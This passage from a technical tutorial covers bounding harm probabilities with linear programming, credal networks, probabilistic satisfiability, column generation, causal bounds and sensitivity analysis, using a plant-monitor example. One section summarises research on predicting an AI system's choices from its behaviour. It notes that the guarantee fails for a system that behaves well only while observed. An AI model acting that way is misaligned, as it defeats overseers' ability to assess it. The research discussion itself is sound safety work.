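The number of combinations grows quickly. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) describes a very simple network with 3³⁰ combinations, more than 200 trillion. Better algorithms avoid listing them all, but Mauá and colleagues show that the general problem is hard even for some simple diagrams. The table gives their results for computing sharp bounds, where "polynomial" means a reasonably fast method exists.

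| Network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of states, predicting the last one | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree: at most one path between nodes and one parent each | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| At most one path between nodes, any number of parents | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Several paths between nodes | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

NP^PP-hard problems are thought to be harder still, because they combine a search for the worst combination with the calculation of a probability for each candidate, which can itself be very slow. However, if every variable has two values and at most one path joins any two nodes, as in the plant's network, the 2U algorithm quickly finds sharp bounds under strong independence. If the network is close to a tree and its variables have few values, another method approximates the bound to any chosen accuracy in reasonable time.

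Prediction along a chain is fast because the calculation can work backwards from the last day. Suppose a healthy pump degrades on any day with probability between 0.01 and 0.02, and a degraded pump is still degraded the next day with probability between 0.2 and 0.5. With one day to go, the upper probability of ending up degraded is 0.02 for a healthy pump and 0.5 for a degraded one. With two days to go, it is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0296 for a healthy pump. Each step needs only a small linear program for each state. Mauá and colleagues prove that strong independence and epistemic irrelevance give the same answer for such predictions, but the answers can differ when we infer earlier states from evidence about later ones.

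For trees, assuming epistemic irrelevance makes the calculation fast, but the bound may be looser than under strong independence. The bound is still valid if strong independence holds, because strong independence implies epistemic irrelevance. However, De Bock (2017) notes in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* that this approach has received much less attention and that few algorithms exist for it.

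### Independence that changes nothing

Some independence assumptions have no effect on the bound, but causal information can lower it. Suppose the engineers discover that power dips cause many of the outages. A dip, W, has probability at most 0.004, and when there is no dip, the monitor is down with probability at most 0.003. Outages then have probability at most 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0070. Without assuming that faults and outages are independent, the upper probability of harm falls from 0.011 to about 0.0083.

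The engineers might also assume that, once the monitor's state is known, a power dip is independent of faults and harm. This would leave the bound at 0.0083. Any distribution that satisfies the assessments can be replaced by one that makes W independent of F and H given M, while keeping the joint probabilities of F, M and H and the conditional probability of W given M. The new distribution still satisfies the assessments, because none of them involves W together with F or H, and it gives the same probability of harm.

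*Probabilistic satisfiability and decomposition* (Douanya Nguetsé, Hansen and Jaumard, 1995) reports a general result of this kind. The ordinary linear program gives the same bounds as a model from Van der Gaag's *Computing Probability Intervals Under Independency Constraints* (1991), which uses a diagram of independence relations to split the problem into groups of variables. The ordinary program's bounds therefore already reflect some independence relations. A modeller who recognises these relations can use them to make the program smaller without defending them as assumptions about the world.

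The independence of faults and outages is different, because the harm event and one of the assessments involve both. Redrawing one independently of the other would change the probability of harm.

### Partly known correlations

For many systems, we know something about which events depend on each other but can't assume that all of them are independent. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) presents Praline, which handles such cases. Datalog is a programming language in which users state facts and rules, and the computer derives what follows. In Praline, facts can have probabilities, and users group the facts that may be correlated. Praline treats facts in different groups as independent, and the joint distribution within a group may be only partly known.

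One of their examples asks whether a path exists through a small network. A first link, which exists with probability 0.6, leads to a junction with two onward routes. Each route has a first link with probability 0.6, followed by a second link with probability 0.7 on one route and 0.8 on the other. Only the two middle links are correlated with each other. If q is the probability that both exist, a path exists with probability

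0.6 × (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.8 × q) = 0.54 − 0.336q.

The program also includes the probability of each middle link given that a further link exists. These probabilities put q between 0.378 and 0.582, so the probability of a path is between about 0.344 and 0.413. Treating the middle links as independent would give q = 0.36 and a path probability of 0.419, both outside these ranges.

The error from assuming independence can be much larger. In a simplified medical program, the assumption gives a patient with chest pain a 0.07% probability of heart disease, while the stated correlations imply between 1.5% and 2.1%. Ignoring the correlations therefore understates the risk in this example by a factor of more than twenty, though the figures are not clinical estimates.

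When several groups have uncertain probabilities, the objective again contains products of unknowns. Praline then determines which facts are positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent, uses this to compute rough but valid bounds, and tightens them until they are within a chosen distance δ of the sharp ones. Wang and colleagues tested it on 30 programs, some with hundreds of thousands of facts. The bounds are reliable only if the user declares the groups correctly, because Praline assumes independence wherever the user omits a correlation.

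### What an action would cause

A safety decision often depends on what would happen if someone changed the system, which a conditional probability may not show. Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger (2025), in *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, imagine a useless vaccine against a disease that exists only in a laboratory. An oracle chooses at random either to infect a person without vaccinating them or to vaccinate them and keep them away from the disease. No vaccinated person falls ill, yet vaccinating everybody would not protect anyone the oracle infects.

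The plant has the same problem. Under the original three assessments, the probability of harm given that the monitor is up is at most 0.002/0.99 ≈ 0.00202. If the owner installs a backup that keeps the monitor running all the time, the upper probability of harm is still 0.011. The engineers' figure of one harmful command in ten applies only to faulty commands that arrived while the monitor was running. Those that arrived during outages, which may be up to 1% of all commands, may be of a kind that the monitor cannot stop. To justify the lower figure, the engineers would need evidence that the monitor would do equally well on these commands.

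Response-function variables turn such questions into linear programs. They classify each case by how it would respond to every possible value of its causes. If a patient either takes a treatment or doesn't, there are four types of patient: those who improve either way, those who improve only with treatment, those who improve only without it, and those who never improve. Nobody can observe a patient's type directly, because only one of the two outcomes occurs for each patient. But the type determines both outcomes, so the program can use the probabilities of the types as its unknowns.

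In *Bounds on Treatment Effects from Studies with Imperfect Compliance*, Balke and Pearl (1997) applied this to trials in which some patients ignore their assignment. Patients also fall into four compliance types, since each may take the treatment always, never, only if assigned to it, or only if not assigned to it. Combining these with the four response types gives 16 unknown probabilities. Each observed frequency is a sum of some of them, and so is the probability of improvement if everyone took the treatment, so an ordinary linear program gives the bounds.

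One of their examples was a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. They simplified the records to yes-or-no values, which gave these proportions:

| | Assigned the drug | Assigned a placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and improved | 0.473 | 0 |
| Took the drug and did not improve | 0.139 | 0 |
| Did not take the drug but improved | 0.073 | 0.081 |
| Did not take the drug or improve | 0.315 | 0.919 |

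Patients in the placebo group had no access to the drug, so the bounds are easy to check by hand. If everyone took the drug, the proportion who improved would be at least 0.473. The 0.388 of the drug group who didn't take it might all improve if they took it, so the proportion would be at most 0.861. If no one took the drug, the proportion would be 0.081. The drug therefore raises the probability of improvement by between 0.392 and 0.780, which are the bounds Balke and Pearl published.

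If the harm is failure to improve, its upper probability when everyone takes the drug is 1 − 0.473 = 0.527. Among patients who took the drug, a smaller proportion, 0.139/0.612 ≈ 0.227, failed to improve. That lower figure would be a safe estimate for everyone only if those who skipped the drug would have responded to it no worse than those who took it. When patients in both groups can depart from their assignment, the calculation is harder, and the linear program can give tighter bounds than this simple argument.

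The program relies on two causal assumptions. Random assignment makes the mix of types the same in both groups, and assignment affects improvement only through taking the drug. The second assumption is built into the list of types. If merely being assigned the drug could help, the list would be missing some outcomes and the bounds could be wrong.

Automated tools now set up such programs from a causal diagram. The R package causaloptim handles problems that remain linear. It derives formulas for the bounds from the corners of the dual program, so users can insert new data without solving the program again. *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte et al., 2024) also covers problems with products of unknowns, which arise when a diagram contains several independent hidden causes. Its method keeps valid outer bounds throughout the search, so it can stop early without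 understating a risk.

Size is still an obstacle, because a yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no causes has 2^(2^k) possible response functions. Harm in the plant has two causes and therefore 16 response functions, but a variable with five causes has over four billion. Ganian and colleagues study the related problem of deciding whether any causal model satisfies a given list of statements. This is NP-complete for linear statements. If the statements can include products of probabilities, it is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. They show that the linear case is manageable when there are few variables with few values each. Their algorithm uses a single hidden variable to select the response function of every observed variable, and finds the hidden variable's distribution with a linear program.

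### What behaviour reveals about an AI system's later choices

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) use causal bounds to study how well an observer can predict an AI system's decisions in a new environment. They assume the system chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under an internal causal model. They also assume the system is grounded, meaning this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment. The observer knows these effects but can't see the model.

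In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to make a good outcome as likely as possible. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which is satisfactory in 40% of patients under either treatment. The observer wants to know which treatment the system would choose for patients who take a second drug that always makes their blood pressure satisfactory.

With treatment 0, 20% of the original patients have both satisfactory blood pressure and a good outcome. The data don't show what the system's model predicts for the 60% whose blood pressure the second drug would change, so the predicted probability of a good outcome in the new environment can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. With treatment 1, 40% have both, and the range is 0.4 to 1. This is the same argument as in the cholestyramine trial, with the 60% taking the place of the patients who skipped the drug.

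The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that fit all the observed behaviour equally well. Under one, treatment 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 and treatment 0 with probability 0.2. Under the other, treatment 1 succeeds with probability 0.4 and treatment 0 with probability 0.8, so the system would choose treatment 0.

In general, let z be the condition that the new environment imposes, and let Y be a utility between 0 and 1. When the system has no further information about the case, their theorem says that an observer can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

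E_d[Y | z]P_d(z) > E_d*[Y | z]P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z).

The subscripts show which decision produced the data. The left-hand side is the lowest value d can have under any model that fits, and the right-hand side is the highest value d* can have. The test is more likely to succeed if the new condition was already common. Suppose 90% of the original patients had satisfactory blood pressure, and 80% of all patients had both satisfactory blood pressure and a good outcome with treatment 1, compared with 30% with treatment 0. The value would then be between 0.8 and 0.9 for treatment 1 and between 0.3 and 0.4 for treatment 0, so the system would not choose treatment 0.

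If d* is an unsafe decision, ruling it out is a safety guarantee, but it depends on demanding assumptions. The observer needs data on the effects of every decision, including those the system rarely takes. The system must also pursue the utility that the observer measures. The theorem would not apply to a system that behaved well only because it was being observed, since that system would be pursuing something else. Bellot and colleagues relax some of their assumptions later in the paper, but they also prove that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system regards its own decisions as harmful or unfair. They see this as a reason to work on the design and inference of world models.

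## Solving programs with too many outcomes to list

The plant example has only six outcomes. A more detailed model might have 30 yes-or-no variables, such as whether each pump, valve and sensor is working, which would give 2³⁰ outcomes, or just over a billion. At eight bytes per number, one row of the linear program would fill 8.6 gigabytes. Each further variable doubles that, so with 60 variables one row would take about nine billion gigabytes.

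Known algorithms solve any linear program in time polynomial in its size, and a program with a thousand outcomes and fifty assessments is routine. But the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a modeller needs a way to solve the program without listing every outcome.

Building the list from the assessments, as described earlier, can shorten it, because outcomes that agree on every assessed event merge into one. *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities* (Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues, 1999) notes that m assessed events give at most 2^m different patterns. Ten assessed events give at most 1,024, however many variables the model has. For each pattern, the modeller uses a logic solver to check whether any outcome fits it and whether any fitting outcome is harmful, then keeps one outcome, a harmful one if possible. This becomes impractical at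 around twenty or thirty assessed events, because each pattern requires solving a separate logic problem.

### Probabilistic satisfiability

Computer scientists call the consistency check probabilistic satisfiability, or PSAT. The task is to decide whether any distribution gives every logical statement in a list its assigned probability. Finger and De Bona, in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, give the example of three friends who share a table at a bar. At least two of them are there every night, yet each claims to go on only 60% of nights. Average attendance must be at least 2, but their claims imply an average of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so they can't all be telling the truth.

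If every probability is 1, PSAT becomes satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false makes all the statements true. PSAT is therefore at least as hard as SAT, which is NP-complete. This means that a positive answer to SAT always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast algorithm for SAT, which nobody has found, would give a fast algorithm for every other problem with this property.

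If a PSAT problem has a solution, it has one that uses at most k + 1 outcomes, where k is the number of assessments, because the program has k + 1 rows, just as for a loss with known moments. Finger and De Bona also show that the probabilities of these outcomes don't need too many digits, so a solution can serve as a short proof even when there are a billion outcomes. PSAT is therefore NP-complete too, and it remains so even for some kinds of statement for which ordinary satisfiability is easy.

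The same limit applies to a worst-case distribution. The plant has three assessments, and its worst case uses four outcomes. Suppose a larger plant has 30 components, each fails with probability at most 0.01, and harm occurs if three or more fail at once. In one worst case, the components form ten groups of three, and each group has a probability of 0.01 that all three of its components fail while all the others work. The probability of harm is then 0.1. This distribution uses 11 of the billion outcomes, one for each group's failure and one in which everything works.

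A short proof of this kind shows that harm can have a probability of 0.1, but a safety case has to show that the probability can't be higher. A proof of that upper bound also contains few numbers, α and one multiplier for each assessment, but the dual's constraint must hold at every outcome. For the 30 components, multipliers of 1/3 and α = 0 give a bound of 30 × 0.01/3 = 0.1. The constraint holds at all billion outcomes because three or more failures give a total of at least 1 and no outcome gives a negative total. Without a short argument like this, checking the constraint is another hard search problem, and the certificate should then include a proof that the search was complete. VIPR files can record such a proof, because the format also covers problems whose unknowns must be whole numbers.

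Conditional assessments don't necessarily make the problem harder. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019), PSAT stays NP-complete as long as no constraint combines probabilities with different conditions. The engineers do combine them when they judge that a faulty command is at least as dangerous with the monitor down as with it up.

### Column generation

Column generation starts with a short list of outcomes and adds others only when they could change the answer. The name comes from the table of numbers that describes the program, where each outcome is a column. The method works as follows:

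1. Choose a few outcomes for which some distribution satisfies the assessments.
2. Solve the linear program with only these outcomes, and record α and the multipliers λᵢ.
3. Search all the outcomes, including those not on the list, for the one with the largest shortfall 1_H(ω) − α − Σ λᵢgᵢ(ω).
4. If no shortfall is positive, stop. Otherwise, add the outcome to the list and return to step 2.

The exchange method for continuous losses follows the same steps, with points on a line in place of logical combinations.

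Suppose the plant's modeller starts with the three outcomes in which the monitor is up. At most 0.02 of commands are faulty and at most a tenth of those cause harm, so the program returns 0.002. Its dual solution has α = 0 and multipliers of 0.1 for faulty commands, 0 for outages and 1 for harm with the monitor up. The table shows the results for the three missing outcomes.

| Outcome not on the list | Total | Required | Shortfall |
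|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty command, monitor down, harm | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Faulty command, monitor down, no harm | 0.1 | 0 | None |
| Sound command, monitor down | 0 | 0 | None |

The modeller adds the first of these and solves again. The answer rises to 0.011 and the outage multiplier to 0.9. The dual solution is now the certificate that passed the check at all six outcomes, so the method stops without adding the other two outcomes to the program.

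With six outcomes, the search in step 3 is a glance at a table. In a large model, it becomes an optimisation problem with one unknown for each yes-or-no variable, so 30 variables give 30 unknowns instead of a billion. To set it up, write f, m and h for numbers that are 1 if the command is faulty, the monitor is down and harm occurs, and 0 otherwise. "A and B" becomes the product ab, "not A" becomes 1 − a, and "A or B" becomes a + b − ab. In the first round for the plant, the shortfall is

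h − 0.1f − f(1 − m)(h − 0.1).

Since harm requires a fault, fh = h, and the expression simplifies to m(h − 0.1f). Its maximum is 0.9, which it reaches when m, f and h are all 1.

Integer programming solvers and MaxSAT solvers can both handle such a problem. MaxSAT is a version of SAT in which each statement has a weight, and the solver looks for the truth values that maximize the total weight of the satisfied statements. Both kinds of problem are NP-hard, so PSAT is still hard with column generation, but the hard part becomes a search for which good software exists.

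Most of the searches can be rough, because any outcome with a positive shortfall is worth adding. Hansen and colleagues recommend using quick trial-and-error methods until they stop finding such outcomes. An exact search must then follow at least once, because a rough search can miss one. They report that the exact search is usually not too slow, because most of the multipliers are 0 at the optimum, which leaves few terms in the expression.

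Finding the starting list can be difficult. Finger and De Bona begin with outcomes that fit the stated probabilities but may be logically impossible, then use column generation to replace them. For the three friends, the list could start with everyone attending on 60% of nights and no one on the rest. That matches the three claims, but an empty table breaks the rule that at least two friends are always there. The best replacement has exactly two friends attending on 90% of nights, with each pair equally often, and still leaves the table empty on the other 10%. The total probability of impossible nights can't be reduced below 0.1, so the claims are inconsistent. The consistency check is therefore the first phase of the computation and uses the same search.

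### Stopping before the end

On a large problem, time may run out before the shortfall reaches 0. Outcomes are then still missing from the list, so the latest answer is only a lower bound on the upper probability and may be too low to serve as an upper bound on the probability of harm. If the plant's modeller had stopped after the first round, the answer of 0.002 would have understated the upper probability by a factor of 5.5.

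As with rounding errors, raising α by the largest shortfall repairs the bound:

upper P(H) ≤ v + s,

where v is the latest answer and s is the largest shortfall over all outcomes. After the plant's first round, this gives 0.002 + 0.9 = 0.902, which is valid but nearly worthless. After the second round, s is 0 and the bound is 0.011. The repaired bound can rise from one round to the next, but every value is valid, so the modeller can keep the lowest one.

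The number s must be a proven limit, not just the largest shortfall a search found. If an integer programming solver stops early after finding an outcome with a shortfall of 0.9 and proving that no outcome has a shortfall above 0.95, the modeller has to add 0.95. If the solver has proved no limit, the unfinished run gives no upper bound.

Raising α is expensive because it pays for the shortfall in every outcome. A cheaper repair is available if the bad outcomes all belong to a rare event. In the plant's first round, the shortfall m(h − 0.1f) is 0 whenever the monitor is up. It is enough to raise the outage multiplier by 0.9, which adds only 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the bound and gives 0.011 without a second round. In general, suppose that an event A has probability at most b, and that the shortfall is at most s everywhere and at most a smaller number r ≥ 0 outside A. Then

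upper P(H) ≤ v + r + (s − r)b.

This requires a second search, restricted to outcomes outside A. It matters most when the harm is very rare. If the true bound is one in a million, a shortfall of one in a million doubles it, and many solvers treat a shortfall that small as zero.

The same caution applies to continuous quantities. *A Primal Perspective on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses column generation to find worst-case distributions for planning problems, and stops searching when no new scenario exceeds a set threshold. In a harm calculation with a threshold of 0.001, the modeller would have to add 0.001 to the result.

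The method can also find the right answer long before it can prove it. If the list for the 30 components already contains the ten group failures and the outcome in which everything works, the program returns the correct answer, 0.1. But a simplex solver is likely to give a multiplier of 1 to one component in each group and 0 to the other two, since that also satisfies every constraint on the short list. Any three components with a multiplier of 0 then form an outcome with a shortfall of 1, so the repaired bound is 1.1. The method may need many more rounds, none of which changes the answer, before the multipliers are spread out enough to prove it.

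Stabilised column generation reduces this waste by keeping the multipliers from jumping between extremes. Good initial multipliers also help, and they can come from simple rules of probability. *Merging the Local and Global Approaches to Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2004) combines local rules, which each tighten the bounds on a small group of statements, with the linear program for the whole problem. The local results speed up the column generation, and the linear program shows whether the local bounds are the best possible. Users also get a step-by-step justification of the final bounds, which would be easier to review than a list of multipliers. For the 30 components, the local rule is Markov's inequality, which gives each component a multiplier of 1/3. The first search then confirms the bound.

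### How large a problem can be solved

*Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic* (Jaumard, Hansen and Poggi de Aragão, 1991) reports solutions to problems with up to 140 variables and 300 clauses. A clause is a statement that joins variables or their negations with "or". With 140 variables, the full list could have about 10⁴² outcomes. The table compares this result with later ones.

| Source | Problem | Time |
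|---|---|---|
| Jaumard and colleagues | 140 variables, 300 clauses | "Reasonable" |
| Hansen and colleagues, on early experiments | 200 statements, 20 of them conditional | 30 minutes |
| Hansen and colleagues, on later experiments | 500 unconditional statements | Not given |
| Hansen and colleagues, on comparisons without numbers | 100 variables, 200 statements, 200 comparisons | About 1,000 seconds |
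| Finger and De Bona, consistent | 400 variables, 400 clauses, 50 probabilities | 0.76 seconds |
| Finger and De Bona, inconsistent | 200 variables, 800 clauses, 100 probabilities | 29.4 seconds |

The times are not comparable, because the machines range from workstations of around 1990 to computers of about 2011. Finger and De Bona's two problems are also consistency checks, which only test whether a distribution exists, while finding a sharp bound takes further rounds.

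Part of their speed comes from handling certain statements separately from probable ones. In older programs, each certain statement had its own row, with a probability of 1. Finger and De Bona instead give the certain statements to a SAT solver, which generates only outcomes that satisfy them. For the problem in the last row of the table, this leaves 101 rows instead of 901. The method is equivalent to deleting impossible outcomes instead of limiting their probability to 0, but on a larger scale.

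They also tried translating each PSAT problem into a single SAT problem, with the probabilities encoded as bits. The number of variables in the translation grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of assessed probabilities. The approach worked with four probabilities, but with six it was almost impractical for the hardest problems.

A problem's difficulty depends on how tightly its statements constrain the variables. In random SAT problems with three variables per clause, almost all instances are satisfiable when there are fewer than about 3 clauses per variable, and almost none are when there are more than 6. Instances at both extremes are easy to solve, while the hard ones cluster around 4.3 clauses per variable, where about half are satisfiable. Researchers call this sudden drop in satisfiability a phase transition. Finger and De Bona also found one in PSAT. With 150 variables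 and 12 probabilities, it occurred at about 3.9 clauses per variable, somewhat lower than in SAT because the probabilities add constraints.

The two timings from Finger and De Bona in the table come from the easy regions on either side of the transition, so a problem of the same size near it could take far longer. Engineering models also differ from the random formulas used in these tests, and may be easier or harder to solve than the tests suggest. Finger and De Bona remarked that people had rarely, if ever, used the earlier programs on practical problems. A modeller should therefore test a solver on smaller versions of the actual model before relying on published problem sizes.

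### Using the structure of the model

The program can be much smaller if each assessment involves only a few variables. The modeller can then divide the variables into small overlapping groups and use the joint probabilities within each group as the unknowns. Extra constraints ensure that neighbouring groups give the same probabilities for the variables they share. Ganian and colleagues prove that this method is fast when the variables have few values and the links between them nearly form a tree. The running time is then exponential only in the size of the largest group.

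For example, suppose that 30 yes-or-no variables form a chain and that each assessment involves only two neighbours. The 29 neighbouring pairs have four combinations each, so the program has 116 unknowns instead of about a billion. The harm event for the 30 components depends on all of them, but the modeller can handle it the same way by adding a running count of failures that stops at 3. Each group then contains only the count so far and the state of the next component, which gives at most 8 combinations per component and 240 in total. This requires no independence assumption, for the reason given in the discussion of decomposition.

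Column generation can also work with richer languages than yes-or-no variables. Finger (2019), in *Extending Description Logic EL++ with Linear Constraints on the Probability of Axioms*, applies it to a description logic, a formal language for stating how categories relate. In his example, a hospital attributes 20% of joint pains to dengue, and the probability that dengue is the cause of a high fever is 5 percentage points higher if the patient also has a rash. The program then finds the lowest and highest probability that a particular patient is a suspected dengue case. Assigning probabilities to whole statements keeps the problem NP-complete, while assigning them to the categories themselves would require exponential time in the worst case.

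This choice makes a statement's probability easy to misread, as Finger acknowledges. "Every C is a D" is true whenever there are no Cs, so the statement is very probable if Cs are rare, whatever D is. Under the plant's worst-case distribution, "no faulty command causes harm while the monitor is up" is true of 99.9% of commands, but the monitor fails to prevent harm from a tenth of the faulty commands it receives. An engineer needs a conditional assessment to describe the monitor's quality.

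### What the 2026 results change

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released solutions to two long-standing problems about linear programming, including an algorithm that solves linear programs in strongly polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that, since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, researchers could solve any linear program in weakly polynomial time, where the guaranteed limit on the number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm's limit doesn't depend on the digits. If the plant's engineers replaced 0.01 with 0.0100000037, the old guarantee would weaken but the new one wouldn't change.

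That helps with exact calculations with very small probabilities, which can involve long fractions. But the number of operations still depends on the number of outcomes and assessments, and the algorithm needs a full list of the outcomes before it can start, even if there are a billion of them.

The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The simplex method moves along edges between corners of the region of permitted solutions. The conjecture was that the shortest such route between any two corners never has more steps than some fixed polynomial in the region's number of sides and dimensions. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle the question. Because the conjecture is false, no rule for choosing the next corner can make the traditional simplex method run in polynomial time on every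 program.

Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited. The smallest counterexample from the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real simplex software doesn't move strictly from corner to corner. For example, it shifts the limits in the program slightly, and earlier research showed that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time. These shifts are another reason to check the multipliers against the original assessments.

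Column generation would have gained little even if the conjecture had been true. The method is in effect the simplex method applied to the full list, with each column looked up when needed. For 30 variables there are about a billion sides, so a bound polynomial in that number would still allow a very long run. Finger and De Bona acknowledge that their method may take exponentially many steps.

A third result of that autumn concerns the search for the missing outcome. Many papers use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that no algorithm for a hard problem can be much faster than exhaustive search. The hypothesis states that any algorithm for SAT with three variables per clause takes at least 2^(cn) time for n variables and some fixed c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that it is false. Lower bounds on the running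 time for PSAT that assume the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported, although some may still be true. The NP-completeness of PSAT does not depend on the hypothesis.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the new algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For clauses of any fixed length, the exponent in its running time grows slightly more slowly than n. He points out that this gives nothing new for NP problems in general, because translating them into SAT adds too many variables. Finger and De Bona's translation of PSAT has this problem, since a hundred probabilities would produce a formula with millions of variables. The searches within column generation use smaller formulas, but there the algorithm would be useful in practice only if it could compete with existing solvers. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step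 Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique most modern SAT solvers use, which adds a new clause after each dead end in the search.

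## Testing how the bound depends on assessments made and left out

The plant's upper probability of 0.011 depends on three assessments and a list of six outcomes. Any of these could be wrong, and the engineers may know things that nobody entered. The modeller already has the multipliers and the worst-case distribution, which show much of how the bound would change with different inputs.

### Multipliers as rates of change

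The plant's certificate gives the bound as

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0 = 0.011,

where 0.02, 0.01 and 0 are the limits in the three rows. Each multiplier is therefore the change in the bound per unit change in its limit. Raising the limit on outages by 0.001 adds 0.0009 to the bound, while raising the limit on faulty commands by 0.001 adds only 0.0001.

These multipliers apply only within a range. The outage multiplier is 0.9 until the limit on outages reaches 0.02. Above that, the bound stays at 0.02 because harm requires a fault. The fault multiplier is 0.1 when the limit on faults is at least 0.01. Below that, it is 1 because every faulty command could then coincide with an outage.

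The University of Washington's *Lecture 13* explains multipliers with the example of a silicon chip manufacturer whose best monthly plan earns $145,000. Each extra wafer adds $5 to the profit, up to 500 wafers. Extra etching time adds nothing, because the plan leaves 50 hours unused. Similarly, loosening an assessment with a multiplier of 0 doesn't change the bound.

The dual's constraints don't contain the limits, so the same multipliers give a valid bound for any new limits, even outside the range. With an outage limit of 0.03 they give 0.029, which is valid but looser than the sharp bound of 0.02. Someone without a solver can therefore update a published bound by hand.

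The ranges also apply only when one limit changes at a time. When two numbers vary together, the range becomes a region in the plane instead of an interval, according to lecture notes from the University of Texas. The multipliers stay the same if the plant's fault limit alone falls to 0.012, or if its outage limit alone rises to 0.018. If both changes happen, outages can cover all the faulty commands, and the sharp bound is 0.012, while the old multipliers give 0.0174.

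In the third assessment's row, the limit is 0 and the engineers' figure of 0.1 appears in the coefficients. For a small change in that figure, the bound therefore changes at a rate equal to the row's multiplier times the probability of the condition in the worst case. In that case, a faulty command meets a working monitor with probability 0.01, so the rate is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, and raising the figure from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.001 to the bound. Although this row has the largest multiplier of the three, the engineers' figure for it has the least influence on the bound.

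When a coefficient changes, the old multipliers may no longer give a valid bound. If the figure is 0.2, the total for a faulty command that does no harm while the monitor is up becomes 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is below the required 0. The modeller must then repair the certificate or solve the program again.

Multipliers can also be ambiguous at the edge of a range. If the outage limit is exactly 0.02, multipliers of 0.1, 0.9 and 1 prove a bound of 0.02, and so do multipliers of 1, 0 and 0. The first set gives the right rate for lowering the outage limit and the second for raising it, but a solver may report only one of them. A theorem in the University of Washington lecture rules out this ambiguity when the solution is nondegenerate, which for the plant means that the worst case gives positive probability to as many outcomes as there are rows. There are four of each with the original limits,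 but the solution is degenerate at an outage limit of 0.02 because only two outcomes have positive probability.

Jansen, de Jong and colleagues (1997), in *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming*, warn that standard software can cause problems in such analyses. A simple precaution is to raise and lower each limit slightly and solve the program again.

### Removing an assessment

A multiplier measures the effect of a small error in an assessment, but the assessment may be badly wrong or have no real evidence to support it. The table compares three tests, each applied to one assessment at a time.

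| Assessment | Raise its figure by 0.001 | Double its figure | Remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.02 of commands are faulty | 0.0111 | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| The monitor is down for at most 0.01 of commands | 0.0119 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harm follows at most 0.1 of faulty commands when the monitor is up | 0.01101 | 0.012 | 0.02 |

Small errors and errors of a factor of two change the bound most when they are in the outage limit. But removing the fault limit raises it by far the most, because every command could then be faulty. Harm could follow the 1% of commands sent during outages and a tenth of the other 99%, so the bound becomes 0.01 + 0.099 = 0.109.

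Removing assessments one at a time can hide their combined effect. Without the outage limit the bound is 0.02, and it stays at 0.02 if the third assessment is also removed. These two assessments lower the bound from 0.02 to 0.011 only when both are included, so the table shows the whole reduction for each of them. Removing the fault limit along with either of the others raises the upper probability to 1.

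It therefore makes sense to remove assessments in groups that share a source. Suppose the monitor's manufacturer supplied both the outage figure and the figure for harm when the monitor is working. A reader who doesn't trust the manufacturer can remove both and use the bound of 0.02.

### When a tiny change can move the bound a long way

Cattaneo (2013) points out that replacing a probability with an interval means choosing two precise values instead of one. If a tiny error in either value could make the computed bound jump, the extra caution of using an interval would be worth little.

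Troffaes and Hable prove that natural extension is stable under small changes exactly when some distribution satisfies every bound strictly, with E[g] < b for every assessment E[g] ≤ b. Stability means that any small enough change in the inputs leaves the linear program solvable and changes its answer only slightly.

The plant passes this test. Suppose 1% of commands are faulty, the monitor is never down and no harm occurs. Then P(F) = 0.01, which is below 0.02, and P(M) = 0, which is below 0.01. The left-hand side of the third row is −0.001, which is below 0.

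Strictness matters because it restricts how far the bound can move when the limits change slightly. Let S be a distribution that is below every limit by at least s, and let W be a worst-case distribution. If someone lowers every limit by a small amount δ, W may violate the new limits, but a mixture with weight δ/s on S and the rest on W satisfies them. The mixture's probability of harm is at most δ/s lower than W's, so the bound can't fall by more than δ/s. A similar mixture limits how far the bound can rise when someone raises the limits. This argument fails if no distribution satisfies every limit strictly, because then no such S exists.

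A modeller can find the largest s by solving another linear program, which adds s to the left-hand side of every row and maximises it. For the plant, the largest s is 0.02/11, or about 0.0018. The assessments stay consistent if every limit falls by less than this amount. A tiny positive s is still a warning, because the multipliers can then be as large as 1/s.

The four-outcome example used earlier to illustrate rounding fails the test. Call the probabilities a, b, c and d. The assessments are

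a + (2/3)b + 2d ≤ 1/2

b + 3c ≤ 3/2

and the gamble of interest has expected value 2b + 2c. Adding a third of the second row to the first gives

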